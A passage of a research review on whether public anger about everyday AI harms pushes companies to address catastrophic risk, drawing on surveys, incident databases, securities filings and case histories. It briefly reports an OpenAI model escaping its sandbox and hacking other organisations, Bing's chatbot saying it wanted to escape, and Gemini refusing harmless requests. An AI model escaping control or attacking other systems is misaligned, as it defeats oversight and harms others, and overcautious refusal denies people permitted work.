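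Some readers overstated the results. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* says the distraction claim "simply is not true". In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concludes only that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present ones, which is closer to what the experiments can support. Participants read five headlines once, and a year of news coverage might have other effects. They could also give every risk a high score, whereas a newspaper editor or a legislator has to choose among them. Still, ratings can reveal a trade-off, as they did among Weber's Argentine farmers.

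### Do everyday harms distract from catastrophe?

There is less evidence on how public anger about everyday harms affects concern about existential risks. Hoes and Gilardi could have tested this, because one of their groups read only about immediate harms. Their article plots that group's ratings of existential risks but gives no estimate of how the headlines changed them. The data are public, so another researcher could calculate the effect.

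If people had a fixed amount of worry about AI, the extinction headlines should have reduced concern about present harms, because they increased concern about extinction. The reported results show no consistent reduction, which is evidence against a fixed amount and so, indirectly, against either concern crowding out the other. But the two concerns differ in strength. Most people already think bias and job losses are likely, and a few headlines may not be enough to change that. Belief in an AI catastrophe is weaker, and a vivid story about a real victim might make catastrophe seem like science fiction in comparison.

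*If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* describes the experiment that comes closest to a direct test. In it, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read one of several stories about harm from AI and rated their concern about AI risks before and after. Every story raised concern, and stories about an identifiable person raised it more than stories built on statistics. This fits the idea that learning about one harm makes people warier of AI in general, but general concern could rise without any change in concern about catastrophe.

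Search data from August 2025 hint that, outside the laboratory, interest in an everyday AI harm can carry over to catastrophic risk. That month the press covered the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who had confided in a chatbot. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) shows that worldwide searches for "AI suicide" jumped, and that searches for "AI extinction" and "AI regulation" rose at about the same time. Earlier events about extinction, including the 2023 statement, had little effect on searches about regulation. If the news about Raine caused all three increases, it made some people curious about extinction too. But searches for "AI extinction" started from a very low level, and Trippenbach and colleagues caution that search data are volatile and don't predict lasting involvement.

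### Which messages make people want to act

Public concern affects a company mainly when people act on it, and several groups have tested which subjects make people want to act. Trippenbach and colleagues, some of whom work at the Seismic Foundation, want the public to demand stronger rules on AI. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions. For each question, they saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling as a reason to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

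Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, although it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, especially among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. These weapons are also a catastrophic risk, so the poor result is specific to extinction, and people may be quite willing to act on other catastrophes.

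Because the method forces people to choose, some theme has to come last even if everyone finds it alarming. The test also measured what people thought would move them, and those predictions can be wrong. In focus groups, people who cared deeply about jobs rarely thought of politics as the remedy and often felt that retraining was their own responsibility. Trippenbach and colleagues say people responded weakly to extinction because they are reluctant to think about death, have a poor grasp of exponential growth and have no personal experience to compare extinction with. They acknowledge that they haven't tested these explanations for AI.

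A larger randomised trial in Britain measured behaviour as well as opinion. The Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, said in a proposal on the funding site Manifund that it wanted to find out why widespread concern about AI produces so little activism. In March 2026, 3,467 British adults read about harms from AI, and the Lab measured their willingness to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post by a technology founder who wants campaigners to lead with everyday harms, summarises the results. On the Lab's index, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action.

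The top score is exactly 100, so the Lab probably scaled every subject against the most effective one. If so, a score of 14 doesn't mean that extinction moved a seventh as many people as environmental harm did. By the end, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation, which is better evidence than a stated intention. But that figure covers everyone in the trial, so it doesn't show which subject led people to sign.

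Jobs did much better in the American test than in the British one. This may be partly because the American test left out environmental harm and had people choose between short messages rather than read about a harm at length. Timing may also matter. During the British trial, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, was in the news for making fake nude images of real people, and in the week the scandal peaked, many more participants wrote angrily about children's safety.

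Both tests put extinction last, and the founder argues in the post that events confirm this. In February 2026 about 300 people joined a London march by PauseAI, which campaigns against extinction risk. It was the group's biggest protest up to then, and the organisers called it a major step forward. In the same period more than 1,800 people signed a petition against a data centre planned for a small town in Pennsylvania, and the developer lost the project. The comparison suggests that most of the pressure on companies will come from people angry about something other than catastrophe. It isn't a fair comparison, though, because signing a petition takes less effort than marching, and people near a building site have an unusually direct interest in it.

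### Moving from present problems to future ones

Campaigners who care about catastrophe could start with harms that people already dislike, then move on to larger dangers. Engagious, an opinion-research firm, tried this with American conservatives and liberals in July and August 2026. Participants listened to a script and turned a dial to show how they felt about each part. According to *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the version that worked best started with jobs, data centres, harm to children and privacy. It then described a recent incident in which an AI model escaped control, and only then raised catastrophic misuse and the threat from AI itself. It finished with proposals for regulation.

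The July script, which relied on warnings from AI company heads Musk, Altman and Amodei, didn't persuade people that catastrophe was plausible. Liberals found the warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August, Engagious replaced the warnings with the story of an OpenAI model that had broken out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and hacked other organizations, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Dangers that had sounded like scaremongering in July now seemed real to them.

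This is some evidence against the idea that concern carries over by itself. Engagious had expected that taking people's present worries seriously would earn enough trust to introduce catastrophic risks, but it found that it also needed a real case of a model out of control. Anger about data centres may have made people willing to listen, but they seem to have been persuaded mainly by the incident. Even that is uncertain, because Engagious made other changes between the rounds, such as admitting that the risks sounded like Hollywood, and focus groups are too small to separate the effects. It also didn't compare this script with one that opened with the incident.

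In another result from July, which may matter more for policy, participants supported all six proposed measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe. These included government testing of AI systems for risks, compulsory reporting of incidents, an emergency "kill switch" and more say for citizens over data centres. Voters who don't worry about catastrophe may therefore still support rules that reduce the risk of it, for other reasons such as distrust of the companies. Conservatives were more supportive of specific measures than of "more regulation", and some liberals doubted that anyone would enforce the rules.

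### How opinion has changed

Attitudes to AI in Britain have become somewhat more negative. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) reports that 52% of UK adults saw more risks than benefits in AI in June 2026, up from 48% in October 2023. The share who saw more benefits than risks fell from 38% to 34%. The June survey had 2,055 respondents, according to RAi UK (2026), the research programme that co-commissioned it. Changes of four points are only a little larger than chance could produce in samples of about that size, but YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* also describes growing concern.

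Familiarity with AI doesn't seem to remove people's worries about it. The youngest adults in the King's survey were more likely than older ones to use AI regularly, but they were also more likely to limit their use, and they saw more risks than benefits in AI.

Accounts conflict on whether concern about losing control of AI has fallen. Trippenbach and colleagues report that it stayed at around 60% in several polls up to 2025. According to the founder's post, the Seismic Foundation found a fall from 67% to 36% in two years. Both accounts draw on Seismic's survey of about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. The steady figure is more credible because Trippenbach works at Seismic. The reported fall might come from comparing differently worded questions.

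The two figures support different answers. If concern about losing control had halved while anger over chatbots and data centres grew, that would suggest everyday harms were crowding out concern about catastrophe, though the drop could have other causes. A steady 60% would suggest that the two kinds of worry rise and fall separately. Both figures predate the escape that alarmed the Engagious groups.

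People who worry about AI may not consider it a leading problem. In Seismic's June 2025 survey, 60% were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. But when people named important problems without prompting, they put AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that many people see AI as one part of a wider set of pressures on their lives. Someone with that view may want help with the cost of living more than they want any rule about AI.

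### From worry to a company's decisions

People's behaviour changes less than their answers to pollsters suggest. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* reports that half of Britons use AI every week, despite worries about privacy and trust. In the King's survey, 42% deliberately limited their use. That could cost companies money, but people who limit their use may still be paying customers, and 70% thought avoiding AI altogether would be difficult or impossible. People also misjudge their own behaviour. King found that self-declared boycotters bought the same products as everyone else.

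Public concern may have more influence through votes. *UK Compass*, which combines focus groups with a survey of 2,774 UK adults, finds that views on AI increasingly affect how people vote. The petition in the Social Change Lab's trial was also aimed at government. Whether such political pressure affects a company's work on catastrophic risk depends on which laws politicians write in response. Trippenbach and colleagues think that anger over suicides could lead to compulsory safety tests and outside audits that would also help against larger dangers, but they warn that it could lead only to age limits for chatbots.

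None of these experiments and surveys measured how companies responded, but the reasons people give for acting are a clue to what a company might do. In the King's survey, the most common reason for limiting AI use was concern about privacy, security and compliance, chosen by 29%, followed by a preference for working in the usual way, at 22%. A company that wants to win back customers worried about privacy has good reason to protect their data better. In the two-task illustration, these customers' caution raises r1, the reward for work on everyday harms, but does not change r2, the reward for work on catastrophic risk.

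## Collections of incidents: which complaints win changes and which become business risks

Researchers have used public databases of AI incidents to study how organisations respond to complaints. Volunteers, researchers and international bodies compile these databases, mostly from news reports. Almost all the incidents are everyday harms, so any lesson about catastrophic risk is an inference.

### What organisations do when people complain

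Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026), in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, studied disputes in which identifiable people made a specific demand of an identifiable organisation. They found 87 candidates by searching the AI Incident Database for words such as "protest", "petition" and "lawsuit", and by adding cases from two academic studies and the news. They excluded manifestos and online arguments that made no concrete demand, and stopped at 43 cases, when further cases added nothing new. One researcher coded every case and two others checked half each. The coder and checkers disagreed on 12 cases, mostly because the checker had found more evidence, and settled those together. A collection made this way can show the range of what happens, but not how often each thing happens.

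Most of the organisations resisted, and Pi and colleagues describe six ways they did so. Some denied responsibility, as Air Canada did when it called the chatbot that had misinformed a passenger "a separate legal entity". Some played down the harm. Cruise, a self-driving car company, initially didn't mention in its report to California regulators that one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian. Others tried to restrict who could challenge them. Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition, argued that an Illinois privacy law didn't apply to a New York company. Officials also defended the software itself, as when Boris Johnson, then Britain's prime minister, called an exam-grading algorithm "robust". Idaho avoided scrutiny by calling its formula for setting disabled people's care budgets a trade secret.

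The sixth response is to make small or slow concessions. Arkansas made exceptions for individual plaintiffs whose home care its software had cut, but resisted changing the software. Idaho agreed in 2017 to replace its formula and still hadn't finished in 2026. Such concessions can end a complaint, or at least exhaust the people making it, without changing much.

Pi and colleagues sort the results into four kinds: relief for individuals, repair or withdrawal of the system, wider reform of policy or law, and little or nothing. Reform can come before relief, as when Character.AI restricted chats for users under 18 before any of the families suing it had won anything.

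Five factors shaped these results. Complainants did better when the harm was tangible and clearly one organisation's doing, when they had allies and publicity, when the organisation had little to lose by giving way, when some authority could enforce a decision, and when they framed their case well. Strength on one factor didn't make up for weakness on another. For example, Clearview's opponents in Europe and the writers who sued Anthropic both had well-documented harms and organised support. The writers could use an American court and won a settlement, but Clearview has avoided paying most of its €95.7 million in European fines by arguing that it is outside the regulators' jurisdiction.

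### Quick wins and stalled demands

Four of the disputes ended within the year they began. In 2020 Stanford's hospital system used an algorithm that left frontline doctors out of its first round of COVID-19 vaccines. The same year, the British exam algorithm lowered nearly 40% of A-level grades. An American charity for people with eating disorders replaced its helpline staff with a chatbot that gave weight-loss tips. In South Korea, the start-up Scatter Lab released Lee Luda, a chatbot that produced hate speech and drew on people's private data from a dating app. In all four cases people could see the harm and who had caused it, and the organisation had an easy alternative. Stanford went back to having people allocate the vaccines, and Britain went back to teachers' grades.

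Pi and colleagues contrast these with three disputes that had publicity and organised support but failed or remain unresolved. Consumer groups opposed facial recognition in São Paulo's metro. Google employees opposed Project Nimbus, a cloud-computing contract with the Israeli government. In March 2023, an open letter asked AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, for at least six months. In each case the complainants worried mainly about future harm, and they asked the other side to give up something it badly wanted to keep. São Paulo had already invested in its system, Google's contract didn't allow it to withdraw, and a pause would have interrupted the whole industry's business.

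The contrast probably makes AI companies look more willing to make changes in response to visible harm than they are. A hospital, a government and a charity can drop an algorithm and go back to their earlier way of working, but OpenAI and Anthropic sell the model itself. Scatter Lab, the only AI company among the four, released a new version of its chatbot in 2022.

Complaints about future harm sometimes succeed. The same collection includes three that did so within a year. Google employees got the company to drop Project Maven, an AI contract with the Pentagon. Campaigners persuaded San Francisco to ban its own agencies from using facial recognition before the technology had spread, although voters loosened the city's controls on police surveillance in 2024. Residents of Peculiar, a small town in Missouri, stopped a data centre from being built.

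In all three cases, the decision-makers could accept the loss from giving way, and the complainants had some leverage over them. Google could do without one military contract, and it needed its engineers. This suggests that the size of the loss matters more than whether the harm has happened yet. But 43 hand-picked cases aren't enough to establish this, because the stalled disputes faced both obstacles at once.

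Only two of the 43 disputes were about catastrophic risk: the pause letter and a hunger strike by an activist who wanted Anthropic to stop racing to build more powerful AI. Pi and colleagues record either a symbolic response or no response to each.

### How often anything changes

A larger collection gives a better idea of frequency. In *What Comes After Harm?*, Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025) studied 1,060 incidents from the volunteer-run AIAAIC repository. They listed possible responses by hand from 200 incidents, then used a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, to look for each response in all 1,060. An incident can appear in several rows of the table.

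| What followed the incident | Share of 1,060 incidents |
|---|---|
| Public statement by the company or person responsible | 51.0% |
| Investigation | 33.7% |
| Lawsuit | 16.6% |
| Removal of content or recall of a product | 11.4% |
| Fine, criminal charge or dismissal | 10.8% |
| Change to the system's design | 10.6% |
| Public outcry | 9.0% |
| Change in law or policy | 7.5% |
| Compensation | 6.1% |
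| End of a product or feature | 4.4% |

AI companies made public statements in 46% of the incidents, redesigned something in 10% and changed their own policies in just under 3%. The statements included apologies, denials and excuses.

Xiao and colleagues say that in many cases a statement was the only public response, but they don't count those cases. Their first reading of the incidents, which gives a rough idea of the number, found a tangible result, such as a refund, a redesign or an investigation with consequences, in 671 incidents. In the other 389, or 37%, nobody is known to have done more than talk or look into the matter. The share in which the company itself only talked must be higher, because regulators or courts produced some of the 671 results.

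The 9% figure for public outcry covers protests, petitions, boycotts and online anger. Lawsuits and investigations are counted in separate rows, so backlash in the broader sense, which includes lawsuits and bad press, was much more common.

Xiao and colleagues don't compare how often companies redesigned a system after an outcry with how often they did so without one. That comparison would be the most useful figure for judging whether backlash works, but it would still be hard to interpret, because worse harms provoke more outcry and also give a company more reason to fix the system.

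The coding adds some uncertainty. The model's labels matched those of human coders for 87% of the actions in a test sample, which is good enough for the broad pattern. But companies rarely end a product, so a few false positives could inflate that count considerably. Counts can also be too low, because a company may retrain a model after a complaint without telling anyone.

### Which harms reach investors

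A company may ignore a complaint and still worry about what it could cost. American securities filings can show which harms companies treat as a threat to their business. Companies that file with the Securities and Exchange Commission must describe their material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would probably consider important, and they can be liable if they mislead investors.

Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, compared these filings with incidents from three databases, sorting both into the same 24 types of risk. For 1,901 incidents, they could check whether the company had disclosed that type of risk beforehand and whether it did so in its next filing. The company disclosed it both times in 845 cases, only afterwards in 99, and only beforehand in seven. In the other 950, half the total, it did not disclose it either time.

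What companies disclosed depended heavily on who bore the harm. They disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, which include errors, malfunctions and security holes, but for only 2% (4 of 169) of incidents that harmed society at large, such as disinformation, mass surveillance and concentrated power. Companies disclose some types of risk more than others, so Allmendinger and colleagues checked whether chance could explain the gap. When they shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents, companies appeared to have disclosed 29% of the harms to society in advance, compared with 1% in the real data.

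In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, a type of risk that Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already warned investors about. That same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80%, but Alphabet did not mention that type of risk in its filings before or after. A student can complain or sue, while a reader who no longer comes across independent news has no obvious claim against Google.

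Allmendinger and colleagues conclude that a harm tends to enter the filings when somebody can make the company pay for it. Fraud fits this explanation. Scammers have used deepfakes in Facebook advertisements, but American law largely shields platforms from liability for what other people post. Companies failed to disclose the risk in 42% of fraud incidents.

Some everyday harms have become business risks. The table shows the share of incidents involving a type of risk that the company disclosed neither before the incident nor in its next filing.

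| Kind of harm | Earlier incidents | Recent incidents |
|---|---|---|
| System failures | 61% (2016–19) | 19% (2024–26) |
| Discrimination and toxic content that demean a group | 85% (before 2024) | 3% (since 2024) |
| Disinformation, surveillance and concentrated power | 99% (before 2024) | 96% (since 2024) |

This is some evidence against carry-over. Companies came to treat discrimination and toxic content as risks to themselves, but their view of harms to society at large hardly changed. In the two-task illustration, r1 rose while the reward for work on more diffuse harms stayed the same.

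However, the evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest. Five companies account for 76% of the incidents, so a few new sentences in their filings can change the figures a lot. Disclosures of many different risks also rose at the same time after ChatGPT's release, and new European rules arrived soon afterwards, so the data can't show that public anger caused the change.

Only 23 of the 1,901 incidents, about 1%, led a company to revise its warning to mention the technology, product or harm involved. In July 2022, after a fatal crash, Tesla revised its warning to name its Full Self-Driving feature. Companies reported the incident itself in only 33 cases.

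Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, found much the same in a separate check of 307 incidents at 21 companies. The companies specifically disclosed four of the incidents (1.3%) within a year, and three more appeared only through their legal consequences. The disclosed incidents tended to have cost a lot of money or led to formal proceedings. The property company Zillow reported an impact of about $304 million, and General Motors reported about $478 million for Cruise.

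Severity seemed to matter less than cost. Companies disclosed two of the 42 most severe incidents, a slightly higher rate than for the rest, but with seven disclosures in all, Chincholikar and Chawla could not detect a pattern.

### What investors do about it

If share prices fell sharply after an AI incident, companies would have a strong reason to prevent the next one. *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (Durongkadej, Hu and Wang, 2024) gives the largest estimate of such a fall. After AI incidents at five American banks and financial firms, their shares fell by an average of 21% more than market movements would predict. Shares in other financial companies fell 0.13% over three days. By comparison, a boycott announcement lowers the average target's share price by about 0.5%.

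An average over five firms can depend almost entirely on one of them. A bank is also a poor guide to a company like Alphabet, where the cost of a single bad chatbot answer is tiny compared with revenue. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that company size may explain why Amazon and Apple rarely disclosed the risks behind their incidents.

Research by Jiang, Neyland and colleagues, published in 2026, found that share prices react less to an incident when the company had already disclosed the risk. Investors may have allowed for the risk in advance, or companies may disclose the kinds of risk that do them little damage. If the warning itself reduces the reaction, companies have a reason to publish broad warnings about AI whether or not they also reduce the danger.

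Investors may also react to harm that hasn't happened yet. Rex Wang Renjie, a finance scholar in Amsterdam, described a test of this in the abstract for a March 2025 finance seminar at National Taiwan University. He used companies' environmental, social and governance ratings as a rough measure of how responsibly they would adopt AI. After ChatGPT's release, shares in low-rated companies did worse than shares in high-rated ones. But these ratings reflect many things besides AI, and investors may have been reacting to one of those.

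Changes in filings and share prices don't necessarily change how companies behave. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its cars after the pedestrian accident, and Meta shut down Facebook's face recognition eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement, but Allmendinger and colleagues credit regulators, courts and the press for such changes, not the filings. Specific disclosures can change behaviour, though. The researchers point out that injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial reports. A general warning that AI may make mistakes is much less likely to have that effect.

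### What the collections predict for catastrophic risk

Complaints about catastrophic risk lack most of what helped other complainants win. The harm is in the future, it would fall on everyone, and the most direct remedy, stopping or slowing development, would cost AI companies the most. Judging by these collections, companies will therefore refuse a general pause, however well known its supporters are.

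Smaller demands look more promising. Pi and colleagues advise people who face a powerful opponent over a future harm to start by gathering evidence and winning procedural safeguards. For AI companies, that could mean outside testing or a duty to report incidents, which would cost far less than a pause. The Maven case also suggests that a company's own engineers might win a limited concession, such as a delay to one launch, where the public would fail.

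Unless the law changes, investors are unlikely to press AI companies hard enough to prevent catastrophes. Shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares, so an accident that killed a million people would cost them about as much as one that only bankrupted the company. A company that acts only in its investors' interests will therefore do too little to prevent the larger accident.

Companies may be more willing to disclose some catastrophic risks than others. Cyberattacks and weapons were among the risks they disclosed most often, probably because an attack can hurt the company as well as the public. They almost never disclosed the risk of concentrated power. Investors may therefore hear about model misuse long before they hear about a gradual loss of human control. OpenAI, which had the most recorded incidents of any developer after Alphabet, is missing from these figures because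 it was private.

The collections are least informative about whether backlash over one harm leads a company to guard against others. Researchers recorded only how an organisation responded to the harm people complained about, and most of the repairs were narrow. LinkedIn, for instance, retrained an algorithm that was biased about names. If LinkedIn had also hired more testers to work on other dangers, the researchers would not have recorded it.

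A serious near miss would change the prediction. If a model escaped its developer's control and damaged other companies' systems, the harm would be visible, the company responsible could be identified, and the victims could sue. Even then, the developer would have no cheap alternative to its own model, so it would probably add safeguards and keep using it.

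## Case histories: products and contracts changed after public complaint

Following individual products over months or years can reveal changes that the incident collections miss, such as a company releasing its next model more carefully. In every case below the company changed something, so the cases can't show how often complaints succeed.

### Meta's Galactica, November 2022

In mid-November 2022 Meta put a demo of Galactica online, a language model trained partly on 48 million scientific papers. Meta said it could summarise research, solve maths problems and write encyclopedia articles. Scientists were the main critics. Silicon Republic reports that testers dismissed some of its output as "pseudo-science", and Gizmodo mentions a fake study on the benefits of eating crushed glass. Meta took the demo down on November 17, two or three days after launch, depending on the account.

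In a statement, the team thanked people for their feedback but gave no reason for halting the demo (reproduced in *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days*, 2022). Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said the team had been "distraught by the vitriol on Twitter". A year later, in VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica*, Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice-president for AI research, said the company had wanted to make sure nobody was misled into using Galactica. A team member admitted, in a comment that Willison (2023) reposted, that eight overstretched people had released the demo "without checks".

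The demo never came back, but according to The Conversation's *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge*, anyone could still get the model's code. A company can watch how people use a demo and block those who misuse it, but it can't do this once they run the model on their own computers.

The outcry over Galactica affected Meta's next release, Llama, in February 2023. Researchers had to apply for access, and LeCun said this was because people had thrown "vitriol at our face" over Galactica. A complaint about invented science had therefore led Meta to restrict who could download a model, which is also one of the few ways to keep an open model from dangerous users. But somebody leaked Llama's files within a week, and in July Meta released Llama 2 for commercial use.

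Two weeks after Meta withdrew Galactica, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which also made things up. ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months. Pineau said that Galactica made things up less than other models did, and that people had expected a finished product when Meta was offering a research project. If she is right, the strength of the backlash depended more on people's expectations than on the model's unreliability.

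### Microsoft's Bing chat, February 2023

In early February 2023, Microsoft gave a limited group access to a new version of its Bing search engine, which included a chatbot based on OpenAI's technology. Some users soon got rude or disturbing replies. In a conversation that the *New York Times* put on its front page, the chatbot told the columnist Kevin Roose that its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine and that it loved him.

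On February 17, about ten days after launch, Microsoft limited users to five questions per conversation and 50 per day, because long conversations seemed to confuse the model. Microsoft gave up little by doing this, since according to its *The new Bing & Edge*, most people found their answer within five questions and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

Other users then complained about the limits. Within five days, Microsoft raised them to six questions per conversation and 60 per day (Windows Central, *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*). By the end of March they stood at 20 and 200 (Tech Newsday, *Microsoft increases Bing Chat's session limit*, 2023). Within six weeks, customers had gotten Microsoft to add a safeguard and then pressed the company to loosen it. Microsoft was also improving the model during that time, so longer conversations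 may have become less risky.

Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, defended the decision to test the chatbot on the public, telling Roose that such problems "would be impossible to discover in the lab". But *'You are irrelevant and doomed'* (Mollman, 2023) describes a complaint that a user in India posted on Microsoft's support forum in November 2022. The complaint quoted similar replies from a chatbot called Sydney, although *Fortune* couldn't confirm that they were genuine. Microsoft said it had been testing earlier versions in India since late 2020.

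Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review advanced models before release. Microsoft dates the board's procedures to 2021, before the complaints about Bing, so the board was not a response to them. The board may not have worked well. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises a *New Yorker* investigation from April 2026, which found that Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Indian users in 2022 without the board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice.

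Microsoft shortened conversations with its chatbot after users complained about its strange replies, which included a declaration of love to a journalist. The company had also skipped its own safety review, a much more worrying failure for catastrophic risk, but users had no way to see that. Their complaints led to no known change to the review board.

### Google's Gemini images, February 2024

Google added a tool for making pictures of people to its Gemini chatbot at the start of February 2024. Later that month, users shared pictures it had made of a black Founding Father, a female pope and a dark-skinned German soldier from the Nazi era. The tool also often refused to make pictures of white people. Conservative commentators accused Google of bias against white people, and Elon Musk was among the critics, as Morris (2024) notes in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as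 complaints surge*. By February 22 Google had stopped the tool from making pictures of people.

Part of the problem was a safeguard that went too far. Earlier image generators had tended to show only white people in some roles, such as doctors. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people to avoid complaints about this, but the change drew complaints from another group. Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, explains that Google hadn't allowed for requests where a range made no sense, and that the model had also become far too cautious about harmless requests.

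Google planned to bring the feature back within weeks, but it returned only in late August, first for paying customers. Raghavan, a senior vice-president, promised "extensive testing" before the return. He also stressed that the Gemini app was separate from Google's underlying models, which suggests he saw the problem as a fault in one product.

In a memo quoted in NPR's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"* (2024), Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff to expect structural changes and "improved launch processes, robust evals and red-teaming". Red-teaming means having testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The memo contains one of the clearest promises in these cases to change how a company decides what to release, and a stricter launch process could help with any danger.

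It is hard to tell whether the complaints about Gemini made Google's AI safer against catastrophe. Testers who look for offensive pictures don't necessarily know how to check whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, published its first safety framework in May 2024, but there is little reason to credit the complaints for it. Anthropic and OpenAI already had frameworks, and companies promised to write them at the Seoul summit the same month.

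### Grok's sexualised images, January 2026

In December 2025 xAI, Musk's AI company, let all users of its Grok chatbot make and edit images. Many used it on X, Musk's social network, to undress women in photographs, and some images appeared to show children. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* cites a count of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. The Center for Countering Digital Hate separately estimated that there were three million sexualised images of women and children, according to LexisNexis (2026).

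Governments quickly joined the victims in objecting. Ofcom (2026), Britain's online safety regulator, contacted X on January 5 and opened a formal investigation on January 12. Malaysia restricted Grok nationwide the same day, according to Daily Sabah's *UK's Ofcom probes X over Grok's sexualized AI images* (2026). xAI announced new limits late on January 14, according to Reuters' *UK regulator says its X deepfake probe will continue* (2026).

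X said it had stopped Grok from editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing. The Media Leader's *Ofcom investigation 'remains ongoing' as X claims to have restricted Grok use* reported that this was understood to apply to Grok's public account on X, for users worldwide. X also said it would block users from generating new images of real people in bikinis or underwear, but only in countries where such images are illegal. That limit is good evidence that legal pressure shaped the concession, because public disgust alone would have been a reason to block the images everywhere.

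The fix was partial. Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes how nine reporters tested Grok after the announcement and found that it still sometimes made such images, even when told that the subject hadn't consented. However, Grok's public account no longer produced them in the same volume, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*.

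Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, but it works slowly. By mid-October it still hadn't decided whether X had broken the law, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). By then X had changed its systems, after Ofcom found that some users who hadn't verified their age could see pornography. The European Commission opened its own investigation on January 26.

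Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies in November. Virginia alleges that they removed standard safeguards to attract users to a product that was behind its competitors. The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot's generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026) reports that Grok's user numbers shot up as people discovered what it could do. If the allegation is true, the missing safeguards brought in customers, and to change the company's behavior, a campaign would have to cost it more than those customers were worth. Rankin's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (2026) reports that the company, now part of SpaceX, says it acted promptly when "bad actors" misused the tool.

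The investigations could affect release decisions more than the complaints did. British law requires a platform to update its risk assessment before making a significant change to its service, and Ofcom is examining whether X did so. But the required assessment covers illegal content and harm to children, and a company could complete it without testing for weapons risks. Outside graders had given xAI low marks for its catastrophic-risk practices before the scandal, and the restrictions it announced in January dealt only with images.

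### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge shooting, February 2026

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people, most of them at a school, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The *Wall Street Journal* reported later that month that OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 over descriptions of violence. Staff had discussed telling the police, but OpenAI decided against it because the messages didn't meet its standard at the time of a credible and imminent threat.

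Canadians were furious, and the federal minister for AI, Evan Solomon, summoned the company to Ottawa. Within a week of the report, OpenAI told the government that it no longer needed to know a target, a method and a time before reporting a user to the police. It said it would have reported the attacker's account under the new standard. It also promised a direct contact with the Canadian police and better detection of banned users who open new accounts, as the attacker had done.

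Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town in April. Outsiders can't easily judge how well the change has lasted, because they can't see which conversations OpenAI reviews and then decides not to report.

The other companies changed what their products can make, while OpenAI changed how it handles dangerous people. OpenAI's change strengthened a system that it could also use against someone planning a much larger attack, but did not affect whether or when it releases a model.

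### Instagram and Google Earth, July 2026

In the summer of 2026, Google and Meta each withdrew an AI feature within about a week of launching it. Google withdrew its feature in Google Earth after a day, according to Stan (2026) in *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later*. Stan writes that Meta's photo tool for Instagram lasted a week, but Campaign India reported in *Meta removes controversial AI feature within days of launch* that Meta removed it within four days.

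People objected to the Instagram tool because users had to opt out of it. Meta said it had "missed the mark", the same phrase Google's Raghavan used about Gemini's images in 2024. Removing the tool ended the immediate complaint but didn't require Meta to ask for consent before launching its next one. Neither Meta nor Google is known to have changed its catastrophic-risk practice as a result.

### Do customers reward restraint?

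In these disputes, people punished companies for doing too much. In early 2026, a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense tested whether customers would reward a company for refusing to allow some uses of its product. The department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic wouldn't allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement.

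On February 27 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would label the company a risk to the military's supply chain, a step that threatened its business with defence contractors. Hours later OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply models for the department's classified work. It said the agreement ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons too, but critics thought the wording was too loose.

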